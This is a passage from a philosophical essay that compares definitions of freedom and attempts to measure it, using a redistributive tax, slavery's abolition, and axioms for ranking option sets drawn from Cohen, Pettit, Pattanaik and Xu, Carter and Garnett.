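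He compares money with tickets in a society that has no money, where the state owns everything. Each person's tickets list what she may do, such as plough a certain field or go to a certain opera, and armed force stops anyone who tries to do something else. Her tickets therefore determine what she is free to do. A sum of money is like a ticket that allows any one of a huge number of combinations of actions. The comparison is imperfect, because a shop can refuse to sell a sweater to someone who has the money, or give it to someone who doesn't. But shops seldom do either, and if the state's officials had the same limited discretion, people's freedom would still depend largely on their tickets.

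The natural reply is that the woman is free to go to Glasgow and merely unable to. People can be free to do things they are unable to do, if only interference counts. A paralysed man is free to cross a square if nobody would stop him were he able to walk. Schmidt puts this kind of definition roughly as follows, where *P* is a person and *φ* is an action:

- *P* is free to *φ* if and only if *P* would probably succeed, supposing that *P* had the internal ability to *φ* and tried.

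Whether Ben is free to take home a coat depends on what we suppose about him. Nobody would stop him if we suppose he has the money, but the shopkeeper would if we suppose only that he can walk, reach and carry. So the reply works only if having money is like being able to walk. Cohen asks us to consider two women who are prevented from boarding a plane. Officials stop one because she has no passport, and airline staff stop the other because she has no ticket. It would be strange to say that the first woman was free to board because the officials would have let her through if she'd had a passport, and it is hard to see why a ticket should be different.

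Friedrich Hayek, the economist and political theorist, counted only intentional coercion as a loss of freedom, so a recession could make people poor without making them unfree. His definition may exclude the recession that cost Ben his job, but not the shopkeeper, who stops Ben on purpose. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff suggested using "liberty" for what the rules permit and "freedom" for what is really possible. No law forbids the trip to Glasgow, so the woman has the liberty to go but not the freedom. Cohen answers that Wolff's reasons for valuing a liberty one cannot use all depend on somebody being able to use it, now or later. He adds that a state that forbade him to visit Australia would insult him, even if he could never afford the fare and had no wish to go. But he thinks this is a reason to care about status rather than the liberty itself.

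Cohen's argument seems right on the non-interference definition, though it doesn't show that Ben should get the money. The philosopher Chris Freiman points out in *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty* that if the railway workers owned the train together, they would also have to remove people who boarded without permission. If the state gave out sweaters by queue or lottery, it would have to stop people who jumped the queue or had no winning ticket. Cohen can agree with this, because he does not claim societies with money are less free than others. He also distinguishes passports from plane tickets, since giving one traveller a passport takes nothing important from anybody else, while giving her a seat means someone else can't have it. The tax is more like the seat. Ann's loss and Ben's gain both count as changes in freedom on the definition that opponents of such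 taxes usually favour.

### Ability

Many philosophers and economists define freedom as the ability to do things. Philippe Van Parijs, a political philosopher who defends an unconditional basic income, says a person has "real freedom" when nobody prevents her from doing what she may want to do and she has the resources and capacities to do it. For Schmidt, someone is free to do something when she is able to try and would probably succeed if she did. She is not able to try if, for example, a device in her brain would stop her from forming the intention.

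Anything can now count as an obstacle, including illness, ignorance, bad weather and a lack of money. The tax increases Ben's freedom and reduces Ann's, and we no longer need Cohen's argument about shopkeepers to reach this conclusion.

Schmidt develops an argument of Kramer's for this definition. If being free to do something required only that nobody would stop us, everyone would be free to jump from the Moon to Jupiter and to do infinitely many other impossible things. Schmidt also imagines twins who are alike except that one is blind. The sighted twin seems to have more freedom, though nobody interferes with either. And it would be odd to call the only inhabitant of a tiny island, with fifty square metres to walk about in, perfectly free because she is alone.

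The drawback is that this definition doesn't distinguish a driver blocked by a landslide from one blocked by a picket line. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, argues that we have a separate word, "unfree", because we care whether an inability comes from other people. Kramer keeps this distinction with three categories. A person is free to do what she is able to do, unfree to do what she could have done if others had not prevented her, and neither free nor unfree to do anything else.

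Schmidt rejects Kramer's causal test for unfreedom, partly because of cases like the street lamp. But if every failure to help counted as making somebody unfree, I would be unfree to live in a golden castle, because society could pool its resources and build me one. He proposes that a person is unfree to do something only if she could have done it under a better available distribution of freedom that somebody could foreseeably have brought about. Calling someone free is then purely descriptive, he says, but calling her unfree requires judging which distributions are better. A government that wanted only to increase what people are able to do could avoid that judgement by not using the word "unfree".

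Defining freedom as ability rules out some familiar rhetoric. A law that lets everyone keep a racehorse adds nothing to the freedom of people who could never afford one. But this definition also allows many claims of expanded freedom that non-interference excludes, since vaccines, hospitals, bridges and sea walls all make people able to do things. The officer can still point out that she can now arrest people wearing blue and keep her job. So defining freedom as ability doesn't rely on an idea of justice, but it gives a determined speaker even more gains to cite.

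### Self-mastery

Positive freedom, in Berlin's sense, requires a person to govern herself. Cravings, fears and ignorance can prevent this, as can other people. This definition rules out the claim that opening a casino next door makes a gambling addict freer, which someone who defines freedom as non-interference would have to accept.

Suppose Ann believes on reflection that she should share her money but is too fond of it to do so. A minister could say that the tax frees her from her greed. If Ben is likely to spend the 1,000 on drink, another minister could say that keeping it from him frees him from his addiction. Berlin feared that a ruler who claims to speak for people's "real" selves could bully or torture them in the name of freedom. Such a ruler can describe almost any compulsion as liberation, so defining freedom as this kind of self-mastery rules out very few policies.

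Another problem is that people can master their desires by giving them up. Berlin compared this to curing the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg. A slave who had learned to want only what her master allowed would have no frustrated desires, but we still wouldn't call her free.

The philosopher John Christman tries to avoid both problems by looking only at how people form their desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view with the example of a Muslim woman who follows the strict teachings of her family and community. She is unfree if indoctrination or deceit produced her wish to conform. She is free if she knew about other reasonable options that were really open to her, weighed them rationally and still chose to conform. On his view, what she wants doesn't affect whether she is free, and forcing her to live differently would never make her freer.

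On Christman's view, the minister can't say that the tax frees Ann. But the tax probably won't change how Ann or Ben forms desires, so the view may not apply to it. The view also requires someone to supply a standard for which options are reasonable and what counts as weighing them rationally, though perhaps that standard can be modest enough for nearly everyone to accept.

### Non-domination

Philip Pettit, the best-known defender of republican freedom, considers a slave with a kind master. The master leaves her alone but could interfere with her whenever he liked. Pettit says she is unfree, because he thinks you are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over you, whether or not they use it. But a law can interfere with you without making you unfree, if political institutions force lawmakers to respect the interests that you and your fellow citizens avow.

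Under this definition, the tax makes Ann poorer without making her less free if an accountable legislature passed the law and she can take a complaint to court. If the 1,000 lets Ben leave a landlord who could evict him on a whim, it makes him freer. The same tax would make Ann less free under a despot who could take as much of her money as he pleased.

The definition also rules out claims about freedom that the non-interference and ability definitions allow. The officer who can now arrest people wearing blue has gained power over others, but her earlier inability to make such arrests did not give anyone arbitrary power over her. Slaveholders lost power over others at abolition, but this did not put them at anyone's mercy. We can reach both conclusions by asking who can do what to whom, without first listing people's rights.

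Applying the word "arbitrary" could still require value judgments. Ann may sincerely avow an interest in keeping her money, so the tax can't be consistent with every interest that citizens avow, and somebody has to decide which interests count. A republican can answer that the test is whether Ann shares control over the law, and that we can check this by looking at elections and courts. But if Ann belongs to a minority that loses every vote, she has very little control even though she can vote. Deciding how much control is enough looks like a question about fairness.

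It is also hard to say how secure people must be to count as free. If the mere possibility of being stabbed made you unfree to walk down a street, nobody would be free to walk anywhere. Pettit therefore requires only that people can't stab you with impunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether it would be enough for 70 per cent of stabbings to lead to a prosecution. Similarly, enough strangers acting together could overpower anyone. Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett reply that a group dominates someone only if its members know one another's intentions and have an obvious way of acting together. Critics answer that too many groups still meet these conditions.

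Kramer and Ian Carter think that non-interference can explain what is wrong with being at somebody's mercy. Someone under arbitrary power is more likely to be interfered with. And if a slave can do as she likes only while flattering her master, she cannot choose any of the many combinations of actions that include not flattering him. Republicans object that a wife is under her husband's power if the norms of her society let him frustrate her choices, however unlikely he is to do it. The dispute affects step 2. If Carter and Kramer are right, the slaveholder's loss counts again, because abolition closed off many combinations of actions to him too.

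### Rights, and the slaveholder's loss

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke distinguished liberty from licence, and thought that a hedge that keeps us out of bogs hardly deserves to be called confinement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many contemporary writers, including the libertarians Robert Nozick and Murray Rothbard, have similarly moralised definitions. On such definitions, as Cohen describes them, interfering with someone reduces his freedom only if he had a moral right to do what he was doing, or the person interfering had no moral right to stop him. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* says more informally that liberty has to do with others not messing with one's stuff.

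Under such definitions, we can't tell whether the tax reduces anyone's freedom until we know who has a right to the 1,000. If it is rightfully Ann's, the tax reduces her freedom, and the shopkeeper who stops Ben doesn't reduce his. If justice gives Ben a claim to it, the tax doesn't reduce Ann's freedom, and withholding the money would reduce Ben's.

Justified punishment is a difficult case for moralised definitions. Huseynli describes attending the trials of a friend accused of drug trafficking, who sat a few metres away in a cage with soldiers around him. Huseynli thought the arrest was unjust, but he also felt that even if his friend had been guilty, there would have been something wrong with preventing people from shaking his hand. If the state has a right to hold a prisoner, a moralised definition implies that imprisonment takes away none of his freedom. Most of us would say that he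 has lost a great deal of freedom, even if he deserves to lose it.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, accepts that under a non-moralised definition of freedom, the abolition of slavery in the United States made slave-owners less free. The law had let them force their slaves to work, restrain them and beat them, and after abolition it would intervene. Zwolinski thinks it was right to take this freedom away, because these acts violated the slaves' rights. He illustrates his claim that "Freedom is one thing; justice is another" by imagining that he could snap his fingers and let you do whatever you wanted, just or unjust. You would be freer, and a second snap that ruled out all your unjust options would take away some of that freedom.

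The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester replied that abolition reduced slave owners' licence but not their liberty, because it ended their power to impose on other people and did not impose on them in turn. He proposes separating three ideas: freedom of action, liberty (freedom from aggression by others), and justice.

Zwolinski and Lester agree about what the slave owners could no longer do, and neither thinks they had any right to do it, but they disagree about whether "liberty" should cover it. Lester can partly answer the charge that he has tacitly assumed a theory of rights, because he treats rights as a separate and subsidiary matter and asks only who is aggressing against whom. In the case of slavery, the owner is plainly the aggressor because he began it. The field where Ben grazes his goat and Ann wants to grow potatoes is a harder case. Ann would be imposing on Ben if she fenced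 it, and Ben would be imposing on Ann if his goat ate her shoots. It is hard to say which of them is the aggressor without first deciding whose field it is.

### The dilemma

Critics of libertarianism have combined these points into a dilemma. Under a neutral definition of freedom, so many things count as gains and losses that the definition doesn't single out the policies its users want. A moralised definition does single them out, but only by assuming a prior theory of rights.

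In *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, Kymlicka uses the neutral half of the argument against the philosopher Antony Flew. Flew defined libertarianism as opposition to any social and legal constraints on individual freedom and, in Kymlicka's reading, identified capitalism with the absence of such constraints. Suppose an 80 per cent tax on inheritance and capital gains turns a large estate into a public park. The heir can no longer do as he likes with the land, but picnickers may now stay, whereas the government would have forced them to leave if he had inherited it. Kymlicka grants that abolishing the tax would create some freedoms, including valuable ones. Using MacCallum's formula, he asks who would have them, and concludes that the tax redistributes the freedom to use the estate.

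A defender of the free market could answer that the picnickers never had a right to be on the estate, so removing them costs no freedom. This answer relies on the moralised definition of freedom, which is one half of the dilemma. Cohen argues that nobody can defend private property by appealing to freedom in this sense, because we can't tell what counts as freedom until we have decided, on other grounds, whether private property is legitimate. Zwolinski, in *Against Moralized Freedom*, also argues that the defence is circular. On this definition, we have our rights because they protect freedom, and freedom is the liberty to do what we have a right to do. He compares this to defining the Bible as the word of God and then using the Bible to prove that God exists.

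Zwolinski points out in *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 2* (2013) that any political theory can claim to let everyone do as they like as long as they respect the rights it gives others. Saying this of libertarianism therefore doesn't help either. A socialist could say that the park belongs to everyone by right and that the inheritance tax therefore took no freedom from the heir. She would be reasoning as the defender of the market does, and she would have to establish the right before she could say anything about freedom.

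The charge of circularity applies only to people who justify rights by appealing to freedom. Zwolinski notes that a libertarian can avoid it by justifying rights in some other way. Her position is then consistent, but she must use that other justification to decide whether to tax the estate, as predicted in step 2. Cohen also allows that someone could keep a neutral definition of freedom, with no property rights built in, and try to show with evidence that markets leave people with more freedom overall. He thought that no one had yet succeeded.

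In *Liberty and justice*, the philosopher Ralf Bader traces the choice between the two kinds of definition to a disagreement about why liberty matters. Some people treat liberty as a constraint that everyone must respect, and others treat it as a good to bring about. People whose goal is to expand freedom hold the second view. A moralised definition suits them poorly, because they could reach their goal by persuading everyone to accept a different list of rights, without changing what anyone can do.

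### How much a definition has to exclude

Defenders of a neutral definition can reply that a definition can be narrow without including moral judgements. Steiner, Carter and Kramer count an action as unfree only if other people's conduct makes it impossible. This excludes bad weather, cravings, wounded pride and neglected duties without requiring a theory of justice. Schmidt sees a considerable advantage in such accounts because people who disagree about justice need not disagree about freedom. A socialist and a libertarian could draw up the same list of what the tax lets Ben do and what it stops Ann from doing.

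The tax opens some actions to Ben and closes others to Ann, and a definition of freedom should count both effects. The critic will object that a definition that produces a two-sided list isn't narrow enough, but we don't reject a definition of "cost" because most projects have costs as well as benefits. Comparing the two sides requires a measure of freedom, and step 2 doesn't rule out finding one.

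Philosophers choose between neutral definitions of freedom by asking why freedom matters, so their values affect which definition they adopt. Schmidt, for example, prefers ability to non-interference partly because people's preferences change and because they learn how to live by trying different ways of living, and only options they can really take are useful for this. But once we have adopted a definition, we can apply it without consulting those values, just as a doctor's concern for her patients' hearts may lead her to measure blood pressure but doesn't affect the reading.

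Defenders of a moralised definition can also reply that theirs may be closer to what people ordinarily mean. Hardly anyone feels less free because murder is illegal. Bader (2018), in *Moralizing liberty*, argues that separating liberty from licence gives us a notion of freedom that matters in itself and is useful in political philosophy. Cohen thinks that moralised definitions conflict with ordinary language, and observes that we naturally say escaped convicts are "still at liberty". Ordinary speech seems to support both sides. But even if it supported only the moralised definition, this wouldn't refute step 2. If the everyday word already includes a judgement about justice, anyone who uses it to choose a policy is relying on that judgement.

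How much this matters depends on whether people agree about the rights in question. Almost everyone now accepts that nobody may own another person, so a moralised definition can exclude the slaveholder's loss without controversy. People disagree about who has a right to Ann's 1,000, so the definition is no use in that case until they agree.

The table compares the five definitions on three cases. It uses Christman's version of self-mastery because the version Berlin feared would let a ruler give whatever answer suited him.

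| Definition | The tax on Ann | A vaccine against a natural disease | Slaveholders after abolition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Ann loses, Ben gains | No gain | Lose some freedom |
| Ability | Ann loses, Ben gains | Gain | Lose some freedom |
| Self-mastery | Probably no change | Probably no change | Probably no change |
| Non-domination | Ben may gain; Ann loses nothing if citizens control the law | No gain | Lose nothing |
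| Moralised | Depends on who has a right to the money | No gain | Lose nothing |

Step 2 looks weakest when freedom is defined as non-domination. This definition excludes the slaveholder's complaint and the officer's new power, and it may even settle the tax case, while relying on much less than a full theory of property. If Ben's landlord can evict him on a whim, that is a reason to give Ben enough money to leave, but no reason to give him more than that. The definition would be stronger still if republicans could explain what makes power "arbitrary" without deciding which of Ann's interests deserve protection.

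But many policies don't affect whether anyone is at anyone else's mercy. Whether the town bans or allows bicycles in its park, neither the old man nor the commuter will be under somebody's arbitrary power. Non-domination therefore rules out both descriptions of the ban and gives the town no basis for choosing. Non-interference, on its own, counts the commuter's lost ride and perhaps a small gain for the old man, but doesn't establish which is larger.

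## Whether freedom can be counted

Whether a ban on cycling in the park makes the town freer depends on how the commuter's lost ride compares with whatever the old man with the stick gains. If we could count freedom as we count votes or kilometres, the town could subtract the losses from the gains. According to step 3 of the objection, no one can do this without relying on other values.

### London and Albania

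The philosopher Charles Taylor compared London with communist Albania to argue that counting freedoms doesn't work. Zwolinski quotes Kymlicka's version of the comparison in *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*. Londoners could vote and practise their religion and Albanians could not, but Albania had few traffic lights, and people there who owned cars could drive more or less as they pleased. Nearly everyone would still say London was freer.

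Counting seems to give the opposite answer. A London driver may stop at ten red lights on her way to work, but she votes only every few years and perhaps goes to church once a week. In Zwolinski's invented annual figures, red lights stop people from acting as they wish 18,623,545 times and the denial of the vote does so 42,658 times, so the lights would restrict freedom about 437 times as much. One could count kinds of action instead, but driving through junctions as one likes is one kind and voting is another, so the count would be tied at one each. Taylor concluded that we call London freer because religion and politics matter more to people than driving without stopping.

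The example leaves out most of what the Albanian government did, including forbidding its citizens to leave the country and imprisoning many who criticised it. A prisoner can't do most of the things that a driver stopped at a red light can do a minute later. So Londoners might well turn out to be freer if we counted everything people could do, rather than how often something stopped them. A fair test would compare two countries that differ only in their traffic lights and their churches, and would need a way to count what people can do.

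### Three axioms and a theorem

Economists have tried to find such a method by ranking option sets, which are lists of the things a person could choose. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked what follows if the ranking meets three plausible conditions. Write A ≻ B if set A offers more freedom than set B, A ∼ B if they offer the same amount, and A ≿ B if A offers at least as much. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, state the conditions, or axioms, roughly as follows:

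1. Indifference between sets with one option: for any x and y, {x} ∼ {y}. Someone with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is.
2. Strict monotonicity: if x and y are different, {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

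Suppose the ranking is also transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The theorem is that only one ranking of finite sets meets all these conditions, where |A| is the number of options in A:

- A ≿ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|.

By the first axiom, {bus} ∼ {tram}. Add a bicycle to both, and by the third axiom {bus, bicycle} ∼ {tram, bicycle}. In the same way, {bicycle} ∼ {ferry}, and adding the tram gives {tram, bicycle} ∼ {tram, ferry}. Together, these give {bus, bicycle} ∼ {tram, ferry}, so two pairs with nothing in common offer the same freedom. Repeating the argument shows that all sets of three tie, then all sets of four, and so on. By the second axiom, {bus, tram} ≻ {bus}. Adding the bicycle to both gives {bus, tram, bicycle} ≻ {bus, bicycle}, and since sets of the same size tie, any three options offer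 more freedom than any two.

None of the axioms refers to health, happiness or justice, so anyone who accepts them can rank a person's option sets by freedom without relying on other values. But Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle", and most writers on the theorem have looked for an axiom to reject.

One reason is that some options are nearly the same. Pattanaik and Xu noticed that someone who can take a blue car or a train seems to have more freedom of choice than someone who can take a blue car or a red car, though each has two options. The problem comes from the third axiom. A red car alone and a train alone may offer the same freedom, but adding the option of a blue car increases freedom less for someone who has the red car than for someone who has the train.

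Many people judge freedom by counting options, at least when the options are listed. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries which of two imaginary patients had more freedom of choice, based on the hospitals their insurance plans covered. Each participant made 15 of these comparisons. Each hospital had one percentage score for its staff and another for its comfort.

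One patient could use only a hospital that scored 80 on both measures, and another could use only a hospital that scored 60 on both. In line with the first axiom, 55 per cent of participants thought the two men were equally free, but 42 per cent thought the man with the better hospital was freer. When one plan gained a third hospital whose scores each differed by a single point from those of the two it already had, 73 per cent thought the patient had more freedom. Even when the added hospital was terrible, scoring 20 and 30, 55 per cent thought it increased the patient's freedom.

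The researchers identified which of 23 rules best fitted each participant's answers. Plain counting fitted best for 38 per cent of participants, and either plain counting or another rule that depends mainly on the number of options fitted best for 68 per cent. When participants were asked which plan was better all things considered, the share best fitted by these number-based rules fell to 16 per cent. So most participants seem to distinguish how much freedom a plan offers from how good it is. But they compared short, ready-made lists and never had to decide what counts as one option.

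The theorem also ranks option sets for one person at a time, and it gives only an order. That isn't enough to set Ann's loss from the tax against Ben's gain. Suppose Ann has 10,000 and Ben has 1,000, and there are only two goods, bread and cloth, which each cost 1 a unit and which people can buy in any amounts. Ann and Ben can then each afford infinitely many combinations, so counting them is useless. Barberà and colleagues mention that one can rank such sets by their volume instead. With two goods the volume is the area of a triangle, which for someone with *m* to spend is *m*²/2. The tax has these effects:

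- Ann: from 50,000,000 to 40,500,000, a loss of 9,500,000
- Ben: from 500,000 to 2,000,000, a gain of 1,500,000

On this measure the tax reduces total freedom by 8,000,000. If we measure each person's freedom by the amount of money she has, the total doesn't change, and if we use the square root of that amount, it rises. All three measures give the same answer about which of two budgets gives a person more freedom, but different answers about how much more, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one of them.

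### Splitting an option into three

Suppose we ignore this problem and simply add up options. Because of the tax, Ann can no longer take a holiday, buy a piano or mend her roof. Ben can now buy a coat, visit his sister, see a dentist or take an evening class. He has gained four options and she has lost three:

- 4 − 3 = 1

The tax expands freedom. But Ann could have gone to Rome, Lisbon or Athens. If we count these as separate options, she has lost five:

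- 4 − 5 = −1

Now the tax reduces freedom, although nothing about the tax, Ann or Ben has changed. Ben's friends can reply that the coat comes in four colours.

Berlin had this difficulty in mind when he wrote that possibilities of action "are not discrete entities like apples". In *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, Garnett (2007) quotes this remark and a similar argument by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who held that one can always make one set of liberties as numerous as another by listing its members more specifically.

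A government might try to avoid the problem by protecting a list of particular liberties instead of overall freedom, as Rawls came to recommend. Garnett replies that people can also have more or less of each liberty on the list. People who may assemble only for five minutes a year on top of a mountain are free to assemble, but they don't have what we call freedom of assembly. Freedom of assembly also can't require that nothing ever stop people from assembling, since two groups can't meet on the same spot at the same time. It requires enough opportunities to assemble, so we need some idea of how many opportunities people have. One could decide what is enough by asking what people need assemblies for, but this would again bring in values other than freedom.

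### Asking what people prefer

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom. He imagined being allowed to get home from the office only by hopping on one leg, or only by walking. Because he would rather walk, he thought it absurd to say that he would have as much "effective freedom" in the first case as in the second. His reasoning also counts against the second axiom, because permission to hop seems to add nothing for someone who may already walk.

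This repair relies on values again, but they are the walker's own rather than the legislator's, which makes it attractive. It has a familiar problem, though. If a person's freedom depends only on how well her options satisfy her preferences, she can become freer by learning to want less, like the slave who wants only what her master allows. Sen didn't hold this view, since he wanted preferences to supplement the amount of choice, not replace it.

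Freedom of choice and preferences are hard to combine in one ranking of opportunity sets. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* proves that a ranking that supplements freedom of choice with preferences, as Sen suggested, is transitive only if the person's preferences already agree with the ranking by freedom wherever that ranking applies. Otherwise, only the strict comparisons are guaranteed to be transitive, so set A may tie with set B, and B with C, without A tying with C.

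The political philosopher Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden used the preferences that a reasonable person might have in someone's position, which needn't be that person's own. According to Barberà and colleagues, they called an option significant if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. They then considered two principles, that adding a significant option increases freedom and that adding an insignificant one makes no difference. Assume that every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then:

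- Adding walking to hopping increases freedom, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}.
- Adding hopping to walking makes no difference, so {walk, hop} ∼ {walk}.
- By the first axiom, {walk} ∼ {hop}.

The last two lines imply {walk, hop} ∼ {hop}, which contradicts the first line. The two principles and the first axiom therefore cannot all be true.

Which of the three to give up seems to depend on why freedom matters. Sugden later argued that adding a significant option can leave a person with less scope for choosing. Suppose someone is thinking hard about three job offers when a fourth arrives that is obviously better. The fourth offer reduces the value of their freedom if freedom matters because difficult choices develop our faculties, but increases it if freedom matters because it lets us get what we want.

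A more cautious rule, which Barberà and colleagues attribute to the economist James Foster, ranks one set at least as high as another when everyone in some reference group would find the best option in the first set at least as good as the best option in the second. Someone has to decide who is in the group. Including only reasonable people requires a judgement about who is reasonable. If the group includes everyone in the society, a survey might settle the matter, but an eccentric's freedom would depend on whether any of his neighbours shared his tastes. Foster's rule also leaves many pairs of sets unranked. If half the group likes cars best and the other half likes trains best, it can't rank a set containing only a car against a set containing only a train.

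### Variety

Another way to deal with the two cars is to count differences between options. *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher 2015) builds on a theory of diversity by the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe. It lists attributes that an option might have, such as being fast or cheap, and gives each one a value. The value of an option set is the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one of its options has, so an attribute that several options share counts only once.

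Suppose that the only relevant attributes are being a car, being a train, being blue and being red, and that the train is neither blue nor red. The table gives the value of the two sets for two choices of weights.

| Weights | {blue car, red car} | {blue car, train} |
|---|---|---|
| Car 5, train 5, blue 1, red 1 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 |
| Car 1, train 1, blue 5, red 5 | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 |

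The first row matches what most people would say, but only because we decided that the kind of vehicle matters more than its colour. Sher acknowledges that one needs "a value judgment about the importance to the agent's freedom" of being able to bring about each attribute.

He also notes that the same mathematics can describe the value of keeping options open for someone who doesn't yet know what she will want tomorrow. A ranking of option sets by this value has exactly the same form as a ranking by diversity, but it depends on what people are likely to prefer, not on what ought to matter to them. This seems to let us get the weights from facts.

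Sher doesn't rely on it entirely, because of cases like that of a citizen who would never criticise her government, out of loyalty. The option of criticising it has no value to her as insurance against a change of mind, since she won't change it. Many people would still object if the government took the option away. Sher therefore combines the two kinds of value. If *ν*\* measures how useful a set of options is to the person, and *ν*° measures the value of simply having access to them, the overall value of the set is:

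- *ν* = *αν*\* + (1 − *α*)*ν*°

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose both *α* and the weights inside *ν*°, so value judgements enter this measure in at least two places.

Counting options can be difficult even after these choices, because each person's options depend on what others do. In Sher's example, a group shares a bicycle. At any given time there is a 1/6 chance that somebody else wants to use it, but people who think they might want it soon keep it in their rooms, so it is missing 1/3 of the time. Each member therefore has only a 2/3 chance of being able to go where she likes. Comparing this arrangement with private ownership would require predicting how much hoarding goes on, which is a hard but ordinary question of fact.

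Judgements about variety may also be less controversial than other value judgements. Garnett, in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, agrees that they reflect human interests, since only our interests lead us to group occupations into writing and baseball rather than by their first letters. But he points out that people who disagree about abortion can agree that a contraceptive and an abortion differ more than two packets of contraceptives do. They would rank the two pairs the same way for variety, though perhaps in opposite ways for value. So an honest legislator might use a measure of variety without taking sides in most moral disputes, though she would still be relying on values that nearly everyone shares.

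### Measuring movement

Ian Carter hopes to measure freedom without relying even on these. As Garnett explains, Carter measures how far a person can physically change her surroundings. He treats space and time as if they came in small, equal units, and he counts combinations of actions a person could perform together, not single actions.

A toy version of this idea, much simpler than Carter's formula, shows why it might give the right answer about London. Suppose a town has three places, a church, a market and a square, and a woman can be in any one of them in each of ten minutes. She has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible itineraries. A red light that keeps her where she is for the first minute leaves her 3⁹ = 19,683. If the government closes the church, she has 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The closure leaves her far fewer itineraries than the light does, and we get this result without saying anything about religion.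 Red lights would have to hold her for four of the ten minutes to leave her fewer than the closure does, with 3⁶ = 729.

However, closing the market would remove as many of her itineraries as closing the church. Carter can accept this because he thinks having freedom is valuable apart from the value of the particular things one is free to do (he calls this its non-specific value). But anyone who thinks closing a church takes away more freedom than closing a market has to reject the measure.

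The answer also depends on the size of the units. If the woman spends three minutes at red lights, she has 3⁷ = 2,187 itineraries left, so the closure is worse. But if we count the north and south halves of each of the three places separately, the lights leave 6⁷ = 279,936 itineraries and the closure leaves 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, so the lights are worse.

Carter recommends units smaller than any movement we are interested in measuring, and Kramer thinks the best size varies with the purposes of the analysis. The choice of units therefore still depends on interests and purposes. Garnett objects that if space and time are infinitely divisible, it isn't clear what a measurement with smaller and smaller units is supposed to approximate.

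Garnett would count the most specific actions a person can carry out. Nobody can move her arm along a path specified down to the last particle, so if being free to do something requires being able to do it, nobody is free to do that. The actions a person can carry out are very numerous but not infinite, and their number doesn't depend on what interests the person counting. In the toy example, we would count the north and south halves of the church separately if the woman could choose which half to stand in.

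A person's knowledge also limits which actions can be counted among his freedoms. Garnett imagines a prisoner whose cell has a combination lock. The prisoner can press any keys he likes, including the right combination, which he doesn't know. Carter treats pressing those keys and opening the lock as one action under two descriptions, which commits Carter to saying either that the prisoner is free to open the lock or that he isn't free to press the keys. On Garnett's account, the prisoner is free to press the keys but not to open the lock, because he doesn't know how to open it. For the same reason, new descriptions of an action add nothing to the count unless the person knows how to act under them. A footballer who can score a goal can't set out to score it at the exact moment an asteroid hits a distant star, so describing the goal that way doesn't add a freedom.

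This seems to be the best answer to the problem of splitting, but it requires us to define freedom as ability, which defenders of non-interference won't want to do. It also determines only how many options there are. Most of the options on Garnett's list would be slightly different ways of moving one's limbs, so a pianist might have far more options than a man with stiff hands who can vote, travel and publish. Garnett leaves open whether some options should count for more than others.

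Steiner, Carter and Kramer also have to decide what to compare a person's freedoms with. Their formulas are versions of F/(F + U), where F is how much she is free to do and U is how much she is unfree to do. Suppose a woman is free to do 6 things and unfree to do 4, which gives 6/10 = 0.6. An invention then creates 5 new possibilities, and other people prevent her from using 3 of them. She is now free to do 8 things, but her score has dropped to 8/15, or about 0.53. Garnett argues that if freedom is ability, we can leave out U and count only what she can do.

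Carter hoped that a physical measure would also account for variety. Someone who can buy one brand of washing powder can already wash her clothes, so a second brand adds little to what she can do. Kramer objected that Carter counts combinations, so washing clothes is counted once with the first brand and again with the second. Carter admitted that his formula might be at fault. Garnett adds the example of two wine lists, one with fifty different kinds of wine and the other with fifty merlots, all at the same price and strength. The first list offers much more variety, but drinking any of these wines has nearly the same physical effects.

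Sugden asked why physics should determine which changes to the world count as large, when a biologist or an artist would choose different ones. Carter replies that a measure can be neutral between people's views about how to live even if we need values to explain why we chose it. Garnett thinks this is basically right, because our reasons for caring about opportunity can help us decide which measure of it is best. We would then need values only to choose the measure, not each time a legislature applies it to a law.

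But even a physical measure may need a moral judgement in the case of slavery. Suppose a slaveholder decides where a slave will be in each of the ten minutes. If we count only where people can take their own bodies, abolition raises the slave's possible itineraries from one to 59,049 and takes none from the slaveholder. But if we also count what he can make her do, he had 59,049 × 59,049 combinations before abolition, or about 3.5 billion, and has 59,049 afterwards, so abolition reduced the total. There may be a neutral reason to leave the slave's movements out of the slaveholder's score, such as that she, not he, does the walking. But if the reason is that nobody should have such power over another person, a moral judgement has decided the result.

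### Adding weights openly

Kramer thinks a measure of overall freedom should give more weight to more important freedoms. He accepts that people sometimes misjudge which freedoms matter, and that this is a reason to value having freedoms whose point we can't yet see. But he argues that our judgements about which freedoms matter are very often correct, so we needn't ignore them.

Weighting the restrictions can preserve the judgement that London is freer than Albania. On Zwolinski's made-up figures, each denial of the vote must count for more than about 437 times as much as a stop at a red light. With a weight of 500, London comes out freer in this respect, and with a weight of 400, Albania does. Nothing in the count supports one weight over the other. We are confident about London because we already think voting matters far more than driving without stopping, and we would reject any weight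 that ranked Albania as freer.

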